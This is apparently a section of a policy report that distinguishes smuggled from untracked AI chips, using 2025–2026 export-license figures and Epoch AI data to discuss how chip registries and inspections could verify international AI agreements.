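### Smuggled chips and untracked chips

A chip is smuggled if someone moved it into a country in breach of export controls. It is untracked if the verifier, the person checking an agreement, does not know where it is and who holds it. The two groups overlap, but the verifier cares about untracked chips.

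| | The verifier knows where the chip is | The verifier does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | A chip in an inspected data center | A licensed H200 in China that nobody has declared |
| **Smuggled** | A server that China's government finds and declares | A server that a broker sold on without leaving a record |

Recent licenses show how large the lawful but untracked group could become. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Companies had applied to ship 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. License records are normally confidential, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.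 The public knows these totals only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to release them.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the released records list the approved orders as "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told the committee in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals therefore do not show how many lawful chips are in China.

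They do show how concentrated lawful purchases can be. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval for 272,000 chips. Alibaba's share was 75,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so Alibaba's share alone could complete the example run in about 193 days. Unlike a gray-market dealer's customers, Alibaba already operates large data centers.

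A license does not ensure that chips can be tracked after delivery. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the conditions for H200 sales include independent testing in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese buyer. Neither condition shows which building the chips are in a year later. BIS would know who had permission to buy them, but an inspector from another country might not.

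Conversely, a government may know about chips that someone smuggled into its territory. China's customs office may have recorded some of them as server imports from Malaysia, and Chinese lenders recorded at least one rack that could not have entered lawfully. If China joined an agreement and declared such chips, the register would include them, even though their export had broken American law. But the owners might fear that declaring the chips would expose their suppliers to prosecution, so the agreement would probably need to protect them.

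Estimates of untracked chips also depend on whether a tracker wants to know who owns the chips or where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 percent) to an owner. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers places only about 15 percent of the world's chips in specific buildings. The catalog covers only the largest and most visible sites, so a fuller search would find more, but the difference shows that a chip's owner is much easier to identify than its location.

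Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit is a judgment, and it is too high to rule out much, since a million H100s could finish the example run in about two weeks.

### What agreements ask of chip tracking

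Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would start by tracking chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. This omission is surprising, because a registry without such measures depends on buyers to report their own violations.

Scher and Thiergart describe steps that would make a registry more reliable. Governments would first declare their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centers, count the hardware and install cameras. After that, the inspectors would mainly have to make sure that no declared chip left and that every new chip went to a monitored site. They say the method depends on preventing smuggling. It also depends on finding any chips hidden before the first count.

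New chips are easier to track than hidden chips are to find. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips and the specialized memory they need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if an agreement covers quite small clusters. The search for hidden chips gets harder as clusters get smaller, and they expect it to fail first. A 1,000-chip data center uses much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

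Proposals differ greatly in how precisely chips must be tracked. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would supervise even small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list its monitoring threshold as the computing power of 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. The evidence from smuggling is fairly encouraging for an agreement that covers only the largest training runs, because those need a rare concentration of chips, but discouraging for one that has to find every cluster of two servers.

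### From an export ban to an agreement

An export ban gives the holder of a smuggled chip a strong reason to hide it. The draft treaty would let a country keep using its chips as long as inspectors could verify that the uses were permitted. A Chinese cloud company that wanted only to run existing models might then prefer to declare its chips, since it could use them openly and get support. Owners could declare many of the chips they hide today for the same reason. The estimated rate of smuggling under the ban is therefore a poor predictor of how many chips people would hide under an agreement.

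Cooperation would also give inspectors better access. Under an agreement, a national government could order every operator to provide its inventory and power bills, whereas BIS has to ask for help abroad.

However, the most serious violator of an agreement could be a government. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents with the resources of a state, while the known smuggling cases mostly involve companies and brokers. A government could supply a guarded site and its own electricity, falsify customs records and punish whistleblowers. The careless messages and hurried label changes that exposed some smugglers would be less likely in a state program. Ansari also finds that the hardware tools most needed to verify treaties, such as meters built into chips, are among the least developed.

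Even an honest government might be unable to prove that it was not hiding a training run. Barnett gives the example of a state that may not want foreign inspectors to see chips in its secret military data centers. If the state refused an inspection, a rival could not tell whether it was protecting ordinary military secrets or a training run.

Lessons from the smuggling cases about how records fail should apply well to agreements, because false leases, copied labels and unreported resales could defeat weak checks under any law. The estimated number of smuggled chips does not predict how many would be smuggled under an agreement, but it matters for the first count of chips, because many of those already smuggled would still exist when the agreement began.

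The smuggling cases also mainly involve American officials trying to keep American-designed chips out of China. They do not show whether Chinese inspectors could verify that there are no undeclared chips in the United States, where a company could hide hardware without smuggling it across a border.
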